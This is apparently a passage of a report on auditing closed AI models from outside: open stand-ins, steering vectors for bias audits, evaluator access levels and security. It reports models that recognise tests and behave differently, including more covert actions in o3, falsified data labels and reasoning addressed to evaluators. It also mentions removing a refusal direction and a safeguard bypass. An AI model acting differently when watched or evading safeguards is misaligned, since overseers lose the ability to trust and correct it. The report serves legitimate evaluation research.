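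With backend access, a researcher can swap the model's bread vector for its cheese vector without changing the sentence. If the model's answer depends on the bread vector, it should change to "milk". Swapping in a random direction should not produce "milk", and the cheese swap should not change answers to unrelated questions. The researcher would repeat the test on other questions. An outsider studying a closed model could run this test only on an open-weight stand-in.

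If "milk" appears only when the researcher swaps bread for cheese, that is good evidence that the model was using its representation of bread. If the answer stays "flour", the model may still have been using that representation. The vector may capture only part of it, or the swap may have come too late in the model to affect the answer.

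## Judging a closed model from outside

A regulator, customer or independent researcher may need to know how a closed model reaches its answers. If they can't access the model's internals, they can study an open-weight model instead or ask the developer for access.

### Using an open model as a stand-in

An open model is a useful stand-in for a closed one only if what researchers find in it also holds for the closed model. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far this is true for eleven models from four families. They could examine the internals of some Llama and Qwen models, but had only API access to GPT and Gemini models. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because neither returns token probabilities.

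The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. For each question, the researchers calculated the log odds of "yes", which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the log odds are ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The calculation needs only two probabilities from an API, and its result equals the model's final activation measured along one direction, the difference between the model's vectors for "yes" and "no". An API user can therefore make this one internal measurement of a closed model.

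The researchers then compared models at three levels:

- **Predictions:** whether two models' log odds rise and fall together from question to question.
- **Attributions:** whether deleting the same sentence from the prompt changes both models' log odds by similar amounts.
- **Mechanisms:** whether the deletion moves both final activations equally far and in a similar direction relative to "yes" and "no", and whether the models attend to the same parts of the prompt. This comparison was possible only between open models.

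They scored agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line prediction from the other's accounts for. These are the medians over pairs of models:

| Comparison in Chlenski and colleagues | Deleting sentences | Deleting single words |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds of the answer | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Effect of each deletion on the log odds | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
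| Distance the final activation moves | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Alignment of that movement with the yes–no direction | 0.201 | 0.019 |

Models that gave the same answer often differed in which sentences supported it, and the last two rows suggest why. Deleting a sentence changes the log odds of "yes" by the distance the final activation moves, times the length of the yes–no direction, times the cosine of the angle between the movement and that direction. Suppose the yes–no direction has length 1 and deleting a sentence moves the activation by 5 in both models. If the cosine is 0.4 in one model and −0.1 in the other, the log odds rise by 2 in the first and fall by 0.5 in the second. The sentence had therefore counted towards "no" in the first model and slightly towards "yes" in the second.

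Attention was the most similar measurement across models, but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about which sentences influenced another model (median r² of 0.005 or less). Two models can therefore have similar attention without using the text in the same way.

The gap between predictions and attributions may partly reflect accuracy, since two models that usually answer correctly will often make the same predictions for that reason alone. Among questions with the same right answer, the prediction and attribution scores were close, at 0.498 and 0.428 for "yes" and 0.407 and 0.429 for "no". When the researchers kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more than predictions did. But the attribution score of 0.451 is still far below the 0.913 or more that random variation in the measurements would have allowed.

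Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o and looked for the sentence in each passage that most influenced the answer. In the third of cases where the top sentence's support for Qwen's answer was strongest, the two models' top sentences matched 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% for a simple method based on word overlap. In the other cases they matched 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the reliable cases.

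The researchers deleted text in this study and suggest injecting or removing concept vectors as a next step. The study is still a reason for caution about the bread example. If swapping the concept of bread for cheese inside an open model changes its answer from "flour" to "milk", it is only a hypothesis that the closed model would do the same. Researchers can't test the swap in the closed model, but they can check whether the two models respond alike to the same changes in the text if the closed model's API returns probabilities.

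### Varying gender inside the model

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, show what an auditor could do with backend access. The usual test for gender bias changes the text, for example by submitting the same loan application once as a woman's and once as a man's. This can miss a bias that depends on subtler cues, and a developer can train a model to pass the tests it expects. Cyberey and colleagues keep the text the same and vary gender in the activations:

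1. Delete any explicit mention of gender from the application, or set it to "unknown".
2. Find a gender vector from other texts, giving more weight to those that the model itself associates strongly with women or men.
3. At one layer, subtract the difference between the activation's amount of gender and the average for neutral texts.
4. Add the gender vector at eleven strengths, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The scale matches the range the model showed on a separate set of texts.
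5. Fit a straight line to the model's answers. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

If h₀ is the average activation for neutral texts, v the scaled gender vector, v̂ the same vector at length 1 and λ the strength, the new activation is:

h′ = h − [(h − h₀)·v̂]v̂ + λv

The middle term removes gender by mean replacement, so every application starts with the same gender value, whatever its wording suggested about the applicant's gender. The last term then injects gender at the chosen strength.

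Cyberey and colleagues tested open models on four simulated decisions: credit scoring, criminal verdicts and sentences, university admissions, and medical diagnosis. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some were adapted to law, finance or medicine. In admissions and diagnosis, both the text test and the steering test found little bias in most models, so steering doesn't produce apparent bias in every task.

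In the criminal cases, the only evidence was a transcript of something the defendant had said, in either African American Language or White Mainstream English. The researchers also tried stating the defendant's race, and steering with race vectors from two different collections of text. In the results for convictions, a positive number means a bias against Black defendants:

| Model in Cyberey and colleagues | Change the dialect | State the race | Steer, dialect vector | Steer, identity vector |
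|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul 7B (legal) | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, but steering towards "Black" made all four convict more often. The sizes of these effects are not strictly comparable, because the text tests give differences between groups in percentage points and the steering tests give slopes.

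Cyberey and colleagues trust the steering results more because the two vectors agree. That agreement shows the measurement is repeatable, but not that it predicts how the model would treat a real defendant. Convicting less often when the prompt states a defendant's race is also real model behaviour. The size of the effect is uncertain too, since Saul's score fell from 19.7 to 4.6 with the other vector, which came from a different layer and had a different scale.

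The credit-scoring results are more convincing because the researchers confirmed them with ordinary text. A negative score means that the model rated men as bad risks more often than women. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.7 when the text stated the applicant's gender and −5.1 under steering. The researchers then left gender out and added first names, using US records of how many girls and boys received each name. The score was −4.3 with names given only to girls or only to boys, and −1.3 when they included names for which up to 10% of recipients were of the other sex.

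In the finance model, stating gender explicitly suggested a bias against women (+1.1), while names (−1.8) and steering (−3.7) suggested a bias against men. Anyone with API access to token probabilities could run the name test, but the steering result gave the researchers a reason to look beyond explicit labels.

They also checked whether steering altered the influence of other facts, such as credit history and savings. For each fact, they calculated what share of the variation in the model's answers it explained. Among the five most influential facts, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names. The method doesn't show which words in a real application lead the model to represent a gender, and it assumes a single direction captures the concept well enough.

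### Three levels of access

To run such an audit on a closed model, outsiders need the developer's cooperation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which puts the AI Act's rules for these models into practice, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels and match them to three standards in the Code. Each level includes everything in the one before:

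| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies, written reasoning, versions without safety training or filters | System prompt, outline of training topics and safety measures | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, outputs of safety filters | Tool settings, detailed methods of the developer's own tests | State of the art |
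| AL3 | Activations, gradients, training with custom objectives | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More innovative |

AL1 might suit a minor update, and AL3 might suit a large jump in capability where the release decision depends on the results. Evaluators would have at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at AL3. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

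Evaluators could inject and remove concepts only at AL3. AL2 would give them the probabilities needed to compare a closed model with a stand-in. Charnock and colleagues describe reading activations as an intermediate kind of access, but they leave it out of their list for AL2, so evaluators at that level couldn't use probes either. They think companies could already provide AL2. The match with the Code is their own interpretation, and they warn that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply with it.

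### Models that recognise a test

The strongest case for access to activations concerns models that behave well because they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception before their release, calls this ability evaluation awareness in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Evaluators who can read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can look for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Apollo, Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview put stated awareness at 0.8% and unstated awareness at 6.5%. The second figure relies on probes and on a model that describes activations in words, so it carries the uncertainties of both methods.

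Recognising a test can also change what a model does. When Apollo and OpenAI deleted remarks about testing from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because this experiment edited text, it is more direct evidence for giving evaluators control over a model's written reasoning than for giving them access to its activations. The evidence for steering comes from Anthropic, which suppressed vectors related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

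Apollo Research asks for access to activations by default wherever evaluators can reasonably suspect this problem. If a company steers its model to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent version of the model. More generally, it wants them to have the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show they don't need it.

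A company could provide a steered version of its model without revealing any activations, but evaluators would then have to trust that the steering vector represents "this is a test". To check this, they would at least need to be able to run the usual controls, with random vectors and vectors for other concepts.

### Leaks, cost and security

Developers worry that outsiders given access to a model could copy it, weaken its safeguards or leak information about it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts on these risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They conclude that every kind of access carries some risk. Even ordinary prompting lets someone train a copy on the model's replies. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the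 riskiest kind of access.

That category covers injection, retraining a model and rewriting its parameters. Some of the dangers they list, such as a hidden backdoor, require a lasting change, whereas an injection changes only the activations of a particular run. But the risk to safeguards applies to both methods. An evaluator who can project out a model's refusal direction may get answers the model would normally refuse to give.

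In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA model, and the complete model soon leaked on BitTorrent. Evaluators don't need the parameters for injection if the developer runs the model for them. But activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, and evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key gave access only to public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. During the same period, a bug in a public website made some sensitive model outputs accessible in principle, though METR believes nobody took them. METR holds credentials for unreleased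 models and for models without safeguards, so a future theft could be more serious.

Many of the proposed remedies come from other industries. Evaluators could work through an API while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, or visit the developer's premises. Developers could limit each account to the access the evaluation requires, log its use and set it to expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues also propose security checks on evaluators before they get access, and contracts that require them to report breaches.

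These measures take up staff time, and longer evaluations can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest having one person at the company coordinate each evaluation and adopting common standards to reduce negotiation. They think such measures can probably keep the risks and burdens manageable, but acknowledge that some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

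### What evaluators received in 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. Developers were already using them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model in February, has sections on suppressing representations of evaluation awareness and on comparing models' internals. Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview describes monitoring activations on a large scale in transcripts from the model's training.

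Apollo had much less to work with. According to the Opus 4.6 card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo received two early versions of the model, on 24 and 26 January. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, and the model was released on 5 February. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no access to the model's internals.

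Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists its evaluations for system cards up to October 2026. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could see the model's chain of thought on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

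In October, Apollo asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, and the model's reasoning included "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Reasoning is less useful as evidence when a model writes it for an audience, which strengthens the argument for access to activations. Apollo lists no work with activations in any of these evaluations.

Government evaluators have had other kinds of access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave American and British government testers several early versions of its safety filters. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Claude Opus 5's hacking abilities in a simulated network, according to the model's July 2026 system card.

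Even this access is voluntary and can have gaps. The institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving the institute access beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations did have access.
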